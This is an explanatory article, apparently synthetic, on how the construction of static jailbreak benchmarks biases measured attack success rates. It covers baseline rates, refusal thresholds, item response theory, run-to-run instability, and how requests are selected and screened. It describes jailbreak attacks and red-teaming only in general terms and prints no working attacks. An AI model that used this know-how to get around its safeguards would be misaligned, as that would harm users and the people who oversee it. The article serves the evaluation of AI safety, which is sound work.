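# How the construction of static jailbreak benchmarks biases measured attack success rates

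## What is a static jailbreak benchmark, and what does its attack success rate measure?

A static jailbreak benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for testing the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers send the same prompts to every model. Each prompt is an attempt to get harmful help that the model would normally refuse to give, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether the attempt worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that worked. Researchers and companies use it to rank models by safety and attack methods by strength, and to show that a defence helps.

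The ASR depends on both the model and how the benchmark's prompts were selected and rewritten, so the same model can have different ASRs on different benchmarks.

### From a request to a rate

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of how this training fails, defined a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′ instead.

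Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer has trained a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The plain question, "Who is the murderer?", is the seed request, and the model refuses it. An attacker then applies a jailbreak method, which rewrites the question, extends it or wraps it in other text to produce the attack prompt. A wrapper that can hold many different seed requests is an attack template. Some methods find their wording by trial and error on a particular model, called the source model. The test measures the safety of the target model, which receives the attack prompt and writes a response. The judge compares that response with the original seed request and records a 1 if the attack succeeded or a 0 if it failed.

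The judge's step is harder than it sounds. If the model answers that the ending is a shock and that readers still argue over the clues, it has neither refused nor named the murderer, so two reasonable judges may label the answer differently.

With one response for each seed request, the ASR is an average of the labels:

ASR = (1/n) Σ J(q_i, y_i)

Here n is the number of seed requests in the file, q_i is the i-th request, y_i is the target model's response to the attack prompt made from q_i, and J is the judge's label, 1 or 0. Σ adds up the labels over all n requests. If 37 of 100 requests are labeled 1, the ASR is 37%. The symbols come from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), whose formula also allows several attempts at each request and counts the request as a success if any attempt succeeds.

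Under that formula, the ASR is a share of requests, not responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, instead average over every pair of seed request and attack prompt in the file, so a request with many attack prompts counts many times. The choice can change the result substantially. Suppose there are ten requests for spoilers with five attack prompts each, and exactly one of the five works for every request. The share of successful responses is 10 out of 50, or 20%, while the share of successful requests is 100%.

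Models comply with some seed requests even without an attack, so the attack does not cause every success counted in the ASR. The share of seed requests that yield an unsafe response with no attack applied is the baseline rate. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons. They sent 264 seed requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first in plain form and then after rewriting them with known jailbreak methods. The judge marked 11.08% of the responses to the plain requests as unsafe and 18.65% of the responses to the attack prompts. The baseline rate was more than half the ASR, which a reader could not tell from the ASR alone.

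The MLCommons team call the difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap. It was negative for three of the eight models, which gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without. Maple and colleagues cannot yet say whether those models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or gave disguised answers that the judge did not decode. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier release of the benchmark, but the team warn against reading the drop as progress in safety, since the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between releases.

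### Fixed files and red teaming

Red teaming is a search for failures. People or programs attack one model, look at its answers and decide what to try next, so each model faces different prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, notes that open-ended red teaming changes the test distribution as new attacks turn up. Red teaming is often not meant to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much of this work as a kind of existence proof, which produces examples of bad behaviour and reveals unknown problems without needing a percentage.

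Fixed files are popular because every model is tested on the same prompts, which makes comparisons look fair and lets other teams repeat them. Zhang and colleagues point out that fixed files also take few resources to run, because the resource-intensive search for attack prompts happens only once, during construction.

Static jailbreak tests and red teaming are easy to confuse in practice, because benchmark files differ in how much they fix. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides a list of 100 harmful requests and a library of attack prompts that particular methods had produced against particular models. A tester can send the 100 plain requests to a new model to get a baseline rate. The tester can also send the stored attack prompts, which is a static jailbreak test in the full sense, or run a fresh attack on the new model, which is red teaming with a fixed list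 of goals. Someone may report any of these results as an "ASR on JailbreakBench", but there is no reason to expect the three numbers to agree.

Stored prompts also don't capture how an attacker would respond after seeing them fail. Chao and colleagues note that attack prompts made against an undefended model give only a lower bound on a defended model's worst-case ASR, and that getting close to the worst case requires an adaptive attack (one adjusted to the model or defence under test).

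### The rate and the quantity behind it

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a hypothetical example in which a new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40% of the time on the same model. The difference is a fact about the prompts and responses tested, but the claim that the new jailbreak is better also covers prompts that nobody has tried. They compare this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about the result as evidence about future patients. The rate in the sample is the estimate, and the unknown rate in the wider population is the estimand.

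NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for ordinary AI tests, separating "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

For jailbreaks somebody has to say what the wider population is. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a probabilistic threat model, an idea from computer security, which has these parts:

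- a success criterion s, which settles for any response whether it really is the harmful behaviour in question;
- a goal distribution 𝒟, the population of harmful requests from which the tested ones should come;
- the conditions C of the attack, such as what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has, and whether the attacker works directly on the target model or on another one.

Once these are settled, the attack success probability α is well defined and can be estimated. It is the chance that a request drawn from 𝒟 and attacked under C yields a response that meets s. For the detective novels, s might be that the response names the murderer, 𝒟 might be the questions readers actually send about endings, and C might allow one message and one reply, with no access to the model's internals.

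Testers normally don't have s or 𝒟, so they use the judge J in place of s and the requests in the file in place of 𝒟. In a static benchmark, the frozen attack prompts also stand in for everything an attacker could try under C. Even the conditions are hard to specify completely. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer et al., 2025) points out that technical settings such as the chat template (the format that marks who is speaking) and quantization (storing a model's parameters at lower precision) differ between studies and often go unreported.

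Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two ASRs is meaningful when two conditions hold. One is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate (the estimands). Jailbreak studies that allow one method a single response per request and another several hundred are doing something similar to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

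In the MLCommons results with no attack applied, the unsafe rate was 1.56% for violent crimes (3 of 192 responses) and 20.31% for sexual content (39 of 192). This gap does not establish that developers guard their models less well against requests for sexual content, because one category may contain an easier test than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues would accept such a comparison if the requests in each category followed what users send. The MLCommons seed requests are not a random sample of each hazard, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge, so each percentage describes responses to 24 particular requests and supports few conclusions beyond them.

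Measurement validity concerns whether each ASR measures its own estimand. It fails when the judge departs from s, or when the requests in the file depart from 𝒟. A precise definition alone does not make a result meaningful. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that one could define an unsafe response as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly without learning anything about safety.

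The main attraction of a fixed file is that every model gets the same treatment, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an identical procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. A test of toxic speech for Canada needs different prompts in English and French to measure the same thing in both. And the same file measures something else when run on a later version of a model if the developer has trained that version on the file. Identical prompts remove one source of unfairness, but they don't guarantee that the resulting numbers reflect safety.

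### Bias and random error

An estimate can miss its target in two ways, and only one of them shrinks as the file grows.

Suppose that, across the whole population of readers' questions about endings, the target model reveals a spoiler 30% of the time, so α is 30%. A tester picks 100 of these questions at random and collects one response to each. The ASR will vary by chance from one such test to another, and this variation is called random error. It arises from the choice of questions and from the responses, because a model normally picks its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt on one occasion and comply on the next. (The chance that a given model complies with a given prompt on one sampled response is its compliance probability for that prompt.) In about 95 out of 100 such tests, the ASR would fall between 21% and 39%. With 10,000 questions, the range narrows to roughly 29% to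 31%.

Now suppose the tester takes questions only about famous novels, whose endings the model gives away 45% of the time. A hundred questions will usually give an ASR between 35% and 55%, and 10,000 will usually give one between 44% and 46%. The larger file gives a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The 15-point difference between 45% and 30% is bias, and more questions about famous novels won't remove it.

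An ordinary margin of error reflects only sampling variation, not the judge's mistakes. This is one reason Maple and colleagues withheld the results for each model within each hazard category. A static benchmark also uses the same requests every time, so rerunning it shows how much the responses vary but not how the score would change with different requests. A stable score over many runs is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

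### Three comparisons

People mostly use ASRs to compare models, attacks or defences. A comparison between models runs the same prompts on different targets. A comparison between attacks keeps the target and the seed requests fixed and changes the method that turns those requests into attack prompts. A comparison between defences tests one model with different protections, or with and without a protection. In each case the reader has to assume that nothing else has changed. Nguyen and colleagues list the judge, the attack settings and the target model's settings as jointly shaping the ASR for a given benchmark. The ASR can also vary with the benchmark file itself.

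One flaw in a file can distort these comparisons in different ways. For example, a spoiler file of 100 requests might include 20 harmless ones, such as "Is this novel part of a series?", and its judge might count any answer as a success. If one model gives away 8 of the 80 real endings and another gives away 16, their true rates are 10% and 20%. But both models also answer the 20 harmless questions, so their measured rates are 28% and 36%. The ranking is still correct, but the second model's rate now looks less than a third higher when it is really double. The harmless questions also shrink the measured gap between two attacks on a single model by a fifth, unless one attack garbles some of those questions so that the model doesn't answer them, which lowers that attack's measured rate.

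Ranking defences by ASR can put a worse defence above a better one. A defence that blocks all 80 harmful requests and answers the 20 harmless questions has an ASR of 20%, while one that refuses every message has an ASR of 0% and ranks first. Chao and colleagues paired each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic to detect defences that refuse too much. The refusal rate on the harmless requests is a separate measure, so a ranking by ASR alone leaves it out.

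## Why do prompts near the refusal threshold have so much influence on the result?

The refusal threshold is the point at which a model is as likely to comply with a prompt as to refuse it. A small change in a model's safety shows up mainly on prompts near that point. Slightly weaker safeguards will often turn a refusal into an answer if the model refuses a prompt about half the time, but rarely if it refuses 99 times in 100. The ASR weights all prompts equally, so it changes much more when the benchmark contains many near-threshold prompts.

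The chatbot that keeps the endings of detective novels secret might refuse "Who is the murderer?" almost every time and be much less consistent about "Should I keep an eye on the butler?" The measured attack success rate would change with every adjustment the developer makes if the benchmark were full of butler questions, but would hardly change if it were full of murderer questions.

### The threshold as a curve

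Suppose that every pairing of a model with a prompt has a margin, m, which is the prompt's distance from that model's refusal threshold. At m = 0 the model is equally likely to comply or refuse. A positive margin makes compliance more likely and a negative one makes refusal more likely. The logistic function turns the margin into a compliance probability:

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here e is the constant 2.718. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

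For example, a developer might retrain a model and accidentally add one unit to the margin of every prompt. The table shows the effect on prompts that started at different distances from the threshold.

| Margin before | Compliance before | Compliance after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |

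The same loss of safety in a model can produce very different changes in ASR. If a tester's file contained only prompts at the threshold, the ASR would rise from 50% to 73%, and the tester might well hold back the release. If the prompts were all five units below the threshold, the ASR would rise from 0.7% to 1.8%, or about one more success per 100 prompts, which is easy to attribute to chance.

Reporting the change as a ratio doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the change look larger for the firmly refused prompts than for those at the threshold. The rate on the firmly refused prompts nearly tripled, while the rate at the threshold grew by less than half. The odds of compliance grow by a factor of about 2.7 in every row. But the ASR is an average of labels, and multiplying the odds by the same factor moves that average a lot in the middle of the curve and very little at the ends.

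### When the mix reverses a ranking

The mix of prompts can also change which of two models looks safer. In a second illustration, model X complies with 60% of near-threshold prompts and 2% of firmly refused ones, while model Y complies with 40% and 10%. If 80% of the prompts are near-threshold, X's expected ASR is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 2% = 48.4%.

| Composition of the file | ASR of model X | ASR of model Y | Safer by ASR |
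|---|---|---|---|
| 80% near-threshold, 20% firmly refused | 48.4% | 34.0% | Y |
| 20% near-threshold, 80% firmly refused | 13.6% | 16.0% | X |

The two models have the same attack success rate, 18.6%, when near-threshold prompts make up two sevenths of the benchmark. Y looks safer when the share is higher, and X looks safer when it is lower.

Both rankings are measured correctly, because X is laxer on borderline requests and Y fails more often on requests that both models usually refuse. Which model is safer overall depends on what people will ask and how much harm each answer could do. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to state this goal distribution in advance. A benchmark can easily end up with a mix of requests that nobody chose, for instance because its builders screened out requests that every model refused, or because an optimiser stopped at the first wording that worked.

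The reversal requires the models to differ in more than one way. If Y's margin were lower than X's by the same amount on every prompt, Y would comply less often on every prompt, and no mix of prompts could make X look safer. In the example, X's margin is about 0.8 units higher than Y's on the near-threshold prompts and about 1.7 units lower on the others. So whether such reversals happen in practice depends partly on whether real models differ in safety along a single scale.

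### How well the curve fits real models

Exam designers have used the same curve for decades, under the name item response theory, to work out how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight benchmarks, five of which test whether models refuse harmful requests. Their formula gives the probability of a safe response:

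P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The model's safety is θ and the prompt's difficulty is b. When θ equals b, the chance of a safe response is 50%, so b marks the threshold. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with θ around the threshold. On a harmful request, compliance is the unsafe outcome, so the margin in the earlier formula is m = a(b − θ).

The one-unit example assumed that all prompts have the same slope a, so that a change in safety moves every prompt's margin equally. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that assumption and rejected it on all eight benchmarks. Within each benchmark, the fitted values of a varied roughly tenfold. The same improvement in θ therefore shifts some margins about ten times as far as others, and a prompt's influence depends on its slope as well as its distance from the threshold.

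A single scale of safety also fitted the data poorly. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' scores across the benchmarks, and three explained 77%. The models' estimated abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so two models are less likely to swap ranks between them. But AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, grouped with a health benchmark on a separate factor, so two sets of harmful requests can rank models differently. Differences in judging methods may explain part of that split, since AdvBench and the health benchmark were the only two of the eight to use string matching, which searches the response for set phrases.

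Even a crude version of the curve can help predict ASR. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) fitted one with equal slopes to the responses of 50 models and used it to predict the ASR of 29 others on 2,622 prompts. With five responses from a new model, the prediction was off by 12.5 percentage points on average. That is respectable, given that five raw labels can only produce an ASR in steps of 20 points.

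These fits describe differences between models, not how much a single model's answers vary when it sees the same prompt again. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response from each model to each prompt. If half of the models at some level of safety comply with a prompt, each of them might comply half the time, or half might always comply and the rest never. Distinguishing these cases requires sampling each model repeatedly on the same prompt.

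### The same prompt on another run

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak applied, to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, while at 1.0 it samples from its own unaltered probabilities. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so a new seed gives a new random draw.

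A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Larsen counts a flip when the responses to a prompt did not all get the same label. He also defines a Safety Stability Index for each prompt:

SSI = (number of responses with the most common label) / (number of responses)

One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, which gives an index of 11/20, or 0.55. A prompt whose responses all get the same label scores 1.

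Across the five seeds, between 5% and 12% of prompts flipped at temperature 0, and between 12% and 24% did at temperature 1.0.

| Temperature | Flips, Gemma 3 12B | Flips, Llama 3.1 8B | Flips, Qwen 2.5 7B | Flips, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

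The flip rates at temperature 0 should be zero, because a model that always picks the most likely word should give the same response whatever the seed. Larsen attributes much of the variation to tiny rounding differences in GPU arithmetic, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely words. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical responses for only 154 of the 876 prompts.

The judge gave different labels to the same text for 9 of the 154 prompts with five identical responses, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge and not from the model. Larsen calls this a lower bound because the check covers only those prompts. The judge's real share could be much larger, since it flipped on 5.8% of them and the overall flip rate for Qwen 2.5 was only 9.2%. For Llama the same check found 1 such case among 643 prompts, so the judge's noise varies with the model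 under test.

The flip rates also overstate the problem for an ASR, because they are based on three labels and an ASR has only two outcomes. With all 20 runs pooled, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped under the three labels. Counting partial answers as compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals reduced it to 11.4%. A prompt also counts as flipped even if only one of its 20 responses differs from the rest. Larsen calls a prompt unstable when fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agree, which was true of 7% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model.

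The threshold model predicts that instability should be concentrated among prompts with middling compliance. In all four models, stability fell as compliance rose, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a prompt that a model always refuses must have a stability index of 1. Larsen's more revealing breakdown by keyword showed that, for Llama, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. He suggests that responses are unstable where the harm is open to dispute. If so, a comparison that depends on the near-threshold prompts in a set like this may largely measure how models handle copyright requests.

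Commercial models also vary between runs. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated the same prompts at temperature 0, the labels on the Do-Not-Answer benchmark differed for 2.8% of prompts in the median case. The figure was 25% on TruthfulQA, where the label depends on whether a similarity score passes a cutoff. A judge with a sharp cutoff has its own threshold, so a slight change in wording can change the label of a response near it.

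The average ASR can stay steady even when a model's answers to individual prompts vary, because flips between refusal and compliance can largely cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the success probability of each of 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average ASR with one response per prompt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, even though individual prompts' probabilities became much more spread out.

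### Separating models and staying stable

Despite this noise, near-threshold prompts are better for detecting a change in safety. Suppose each of 100 prompts is run once before and once after the developer's accidental one-unit change. If the prompts are at the threshold, the ASR rises by 23 points, more than three times the standard deviation of that difference, which is about 7 points. If they are five units below it, the ASR rises by 1.1 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.6. It would take roughly 2,300 of these firmly refused prompts to show the change as clearly as 100 at the threshold.

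Item response theory has a general expression for this, the Fisher information of a prompt, which measures how much one response reveals about the model's safety:

I = a² P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the probability of a safe response, P, is 50%. It is below 0.01 when the model complies 0.7% of the time. Information also grows with the square of the slope, a, so a prompt with twice the slope gives four times the information at the same P.

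Prompts that most models firmly refuse do little to distinguish between those models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed existing results for 77 models on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues. In that set, 67 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, compared with 19 on HarmBench. The team argue that the fitted curves can still separate models with such high scores, citing two models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 that lie almost five units apart on the fitted scale. Over 1,000 dialogues, however, those scores correspond to 43 unsafe responses and 1. The safer model's exact position therefore depends on a single unsafe response, and a second run could easily produce none or two.

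A tie near zero is a valid result when the question is whether models ever give a certain kind of dangerous help and all of them refuse every time. It becomes a problem when someone wants a ranking and bases it on differences of one or two responses.

A few well-chosen prompts can be enough to approximate a benchmark's full ranking of models. Spagliardi and colleagues tested an adaptive method in which a program picks the prompt expected to be most informative given the model's responses so far. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six adaptively chosen prompts per model produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. On HarmBench, random prompts did just as well, so the benefit depends on the benchmark.

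When benchmark builders choose prompts for being informative, the raw ASR no longer describes any ordinary mix of requests. In the earlier illustration, X's ASR was 14.4 points above Y's on the file rich in near-threshold prompts and 2.4 points below it on the other file. If most real requests were the kind that models firmly refuse, the 14.4-point gap would be a very poor estimate of the difference in use.

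Fonseca Rivera and colleagues correct for this by using each new model's performance on the short test to estimate its score on the full benchmark. They learn how the two are related from models whose full scores are known. With about ten adaptively chosen prompts, the error on HarmBench and two other benchmarks was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random ones. The team say that recovering a benchmark's score from fewer prompts doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

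### Few studies measure the distance

A benchmark's builders could describe its mix of prompts if they knew how far each one was from the refusal threshold. Few studies measure that distance directly, and most of those that do have another purpose.

The most obvious way to tell whether a prompt is near the threshold is to send it many times and count the refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, did this with 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. It scored 25 outputs for each prompt, five from each of five separate chains of reasoning. The researchers wanted unambiguous examples for studying the model's internal workings, so they kept a prompt only if at least 80% of its outputs were clear refusals or at least 80% were clear compliance. They discarded the rest, which are the prompts that matter most here.

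*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) suggests that such prompts may be rare. Jordan pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, most of them harmless requests that merely look unsafe, and sent each prompt once to each of six commercial models. He then sent every refused prompt four more times, except for the 601 in the openly harmful group. A prompt counted as mixed if two judges agreed on at least three of the four new labels and those labels included both a refusal and something else. Between 9 and 144 prompts per model were mixed, which is under 2% of the pool for every model.

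The true number is probably higher. A prompt with a 10% compliance probability will draw four refusals in a row about two times out of three, and Jordan did not retest prompts that a model had answered the first time. He also has no figures for openly harmful prompts, which jailbreak benchmarks mainly test. Larsen's much higher flip rates don't contradict Jordan's results, because they come from smaller models, with 20 responses per prompt and finer-grained labels.

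Estimating the probability that a model complies with a prompt takes many responses. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), a study of repeated attacks, uses a standard method for estimating a success probability from a few trials. The method starts with a Beta distribution, which covers probabilities from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. After k successes in n trials, the parameters become α + k and β + n − k. If every probability is equally likely at the start (α = β = 1), one refusal lowers the average estimate of the compliance probability from 50% to only 33%, and twenty refusals in a row lower it to 4.5%. A benchmark run with one response per prompt therefore provides very little information about which prompts are close to the threshold.

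Testers can estimate a model's tendency to refuse with less computation by reading its word probabilities instead of sampling responses repeatedly. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability that a small Llama model would open its response with "I can't" as a continuous measure of this tendency. The method works only where testers can see those probabilities, and it is rough. When checked against labelled responses, the measure scored 0.764 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one prompt that the model refused and one that it answered, the measure would put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

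With any of these methods, a prompt's place on the scale can change. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the difficulty they fit to a prompt depends on the set of models they tested and isn't a property of the prompt itself. The same request can be near the threshold for one model and far below it for another, so a builder who wants to know how a file's prompts are distributed around the threshold has to measure them again for each model.

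## How does the choice of harmful requests shift the result?

Every time benchmark builders write, borrow or discard a request, they change the mix of requests that are close to a model's refusal threshold and requests that are far from it, but they seldom measure that distance. They also decide which harms the benchmark covers and how much each one counts. These choices, all made before anyone applies a jailbreak, can move the attack success rate (ASR) by many percentage points.

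### Where the requests come from

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write AdvBench, the set of requests on which they tested an automated attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They wrote 50 harmful instructions themselves, then repeatedly showed a random five to a model that does not refuse harmful requests and asked it for ten more. The paper reports a total of 500, though later users count 520. The team wanted requests that most developers' models already refused, rather than to settle what a model ought to refuse, and they warned that the set might need adjusting as developers' policies changed.

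To build *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, then wrote requests by hand that would break those rules or widely held norms. The set has 510 requests, of which 110 come with an image. The 400 text requests consist of 200 short, self-contained ones modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 red-teaming competition, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, and 100 "contextual" ones that come with a passage of background material. The team reviewed the list several times to remove or change requests that many people would make for good reasons. Encryption code, for example, is useful both to ransomware gangs and to people who write security software.

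Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and the same competition. They grouped the requests into ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, and required each request to be distinct and achievable in text.

*A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) filtered requests much more strictly. Its benchmark, StrongREJECT, contains 221 new requests, some written by hand and some with language models, and 92 of the 1,311 requests in earlier sources (7%), for a total of 313. The team removed near-duplicates by comparing numerical representations of each request's meaning, dropped requests that models answered readily, and rejected the remaining vague or unanswerable ones by hand. They kept 25 of AdvBench's 520 requests.

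Because of all this borrowing, a model that does well on all four sets has not passed four independent tests. The sets also differ in how severe the harms are. Mazeika and colleagues wanted a good share of their requests to seek help that a search engine could not provide. One of them searched Google for answers to 20 random requests from each of several sets, and found answers for half of those from AdvBench but none of the 20 contextual requests from HarmBench. Souly and colleagues instead required that a person with internet access be able to write a good answer within an hour, so that researchers could publish models' responses without spreading dangerous knowledge. For similar reasons, they avoided details of murder, torture and child abuse. Both policies are sensible, but they mean that the same 20% ASR represents quite different failures on the two sets.

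Within HarmBench, the ASR was considerably higher on contextual requests than on the others. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) states that realistic narrative or personal contexts substantially increase jailbreak success. HarmBench's comparison cannot establish this, though it may be true, because the contextual requests also differ from the others in what is requested. A better test would send the same request with and without its background passage.

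In HarmBench, the ASR was relatively low on copyright requests. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to a stricter test, since the judge counts those as successes only if the response contains the protected text, while a clear attempt is enough for other requests. The largest models had higher rates on copyright requests, probably because small models cannot recite the text even when they try. A quarter of HarmBench's text requests therefore partly measure how much protected text a model has memorized. If two models both complied with 40% of the other 300 text requests, but the small one reproduced 5% of the copyrighted texts and the large one 25%, their overall rates would be 31% and 36%. The large model would look less safe even if both were equally willing to help.

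The wording of a request affects the measured success rate, as does its subject. When Zou and colleagues' attack failed to get certain requests past GPT-3.5, one team member spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each one. Nearly all of them then worked, often with just a single opening phrase changed to one with much the same meaning. Two benchmarks that cover the same harms could therefore give different success rates because they phrase the requests differently.

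### Duplicates, vague requests and requests that need no attack

Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 AdvBench requests ask how to make a bomb. This topic counts 24 times as much as a topic that appears once, and a developer who made a model refuse only these requests could lower its attack success rate by up to 4.6 percentage points.

Duplicates also make a file less informative than its size suggests. If a model answers either all 24 bomb requests or none of them, the ASR from the full file is only about as precise as one from 250 unrelated requests, even if the other 496 requests have nothing in common. This is an extreme case, since a model may well refuse one wording and answer another, but an ordinary margin of error based on 520 requests will still be too narrow.

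Near-duplicate requests cause a further problem when researchers develop an attack on some requests and test it on others. In some experiments, Zou and colleagues tuned an attack on 25 requests and tested it on 100 held-out requests. A random 25 from AdvBench would include at least one bomb request about 70% of the time, and the test requests would probably include several more. Success on those test requests would then count as generalisation, even though the requests were not really new. Mazeika and colleagues guard against this by setting aside 100 of their 510 requests for tuning and forbidding tuning on requests that mean the same as those in the test set.

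Some requests cannot be answered. One in an earlier set was "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?", with no symptoms given. Another asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which Souly and colleagues hope no model has been trained on. How such requests affect the ASR depends on the judge. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 requests for spoilers, 20 of which ask who the murderer is without naming a novel. The model gives away the ending for 24 of the other 80 requests (30%), refuses the remaining 56, and responds to the 20 unanswerable ones by asking which novel the user means. A judge that requires a murderer's name will report an ASR of 24%, while one that counts anything other than a refusal will report 44%.

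Models freely answer some other requests. MaliciousInstruct, another set written by a language model, includes a question about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discusses. Souly and colleagues discarded three categories from earlier sets, covering unlawful practice, politics and lobbying, because models almost always answered those requests.

Such requests raise the baseline rate, though AdvBench had few of them when it was new. With no attack, the rate on 388 of its requests was 0% for two Claude models and PaLM 2, 1.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.0% for GPT-4. Even these small baselines affect comparisons. One version of Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded on 34.3% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 34.5% against GPT-4, which makes the models look about equally vulnerable. But the attack added 32.5 points over the baseline for GPT-3.5 and 26.5 for GPT-4.

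### Screening requests by how models answer them

Response-based screening means keeping or dropping requests according to how certain models respond to them. It is the obvious way to remove requests that need no attack, because those are the ones the models answer when asked directly. Souly and colleagues screened requests with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and searched the responses for a strict list of refusal phrases. It is not entirely clear from their description whether a single answer was enough to remove a request. But they report that the latest models from the major providers refused every request they selected, which suggests a strict rule.

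A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so a benchmark builder who keeps only the refused requests will keep some that the model refused by chance. This selection leads to regression to the mean, the tendency of items picked for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when measured again. Similarly, students with the top marks in one exam often do slightly worse in the next because luck helped some of them the first time.

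Suppose a builder has 1,000 requests. The model has a 2% chance of complying with each request in one half and a 50% chance with each request in the other half. The builder sends each request once, keeps the ones the model refuses, and sends those again with no attack applied. The table shows the expected numbers.

| Compliance probability | Requests at the start | Refused once and kept | Answered the second time |
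|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 490 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 134.8 |

In the second round, the model answers 134.8 of the 740 requests, or about 18%. It answered none of them in the first round, because the builder had removed every request that got an answer. Anyone who applied a jailbreak that had no effect before the second round would see the ASR rise from 0% to 18% and might conclude that the jailbreak worked.

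If p is the compliance probability of each request at the start, the expected rate in the second round is:

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

The denominator counts the requests that the screen keeps, and the numerator counts those that the model then answers. Requiring more refusals reduces the effect. In the same example, the rate falls to 7.6% if the builder keeps only requests that the model refuses three times in a row, and to 3.6% if it must refuse five times. No number of refusals would bring the rate below 2%, which is how often the model answers the requests in the file that it refuses most consistently.

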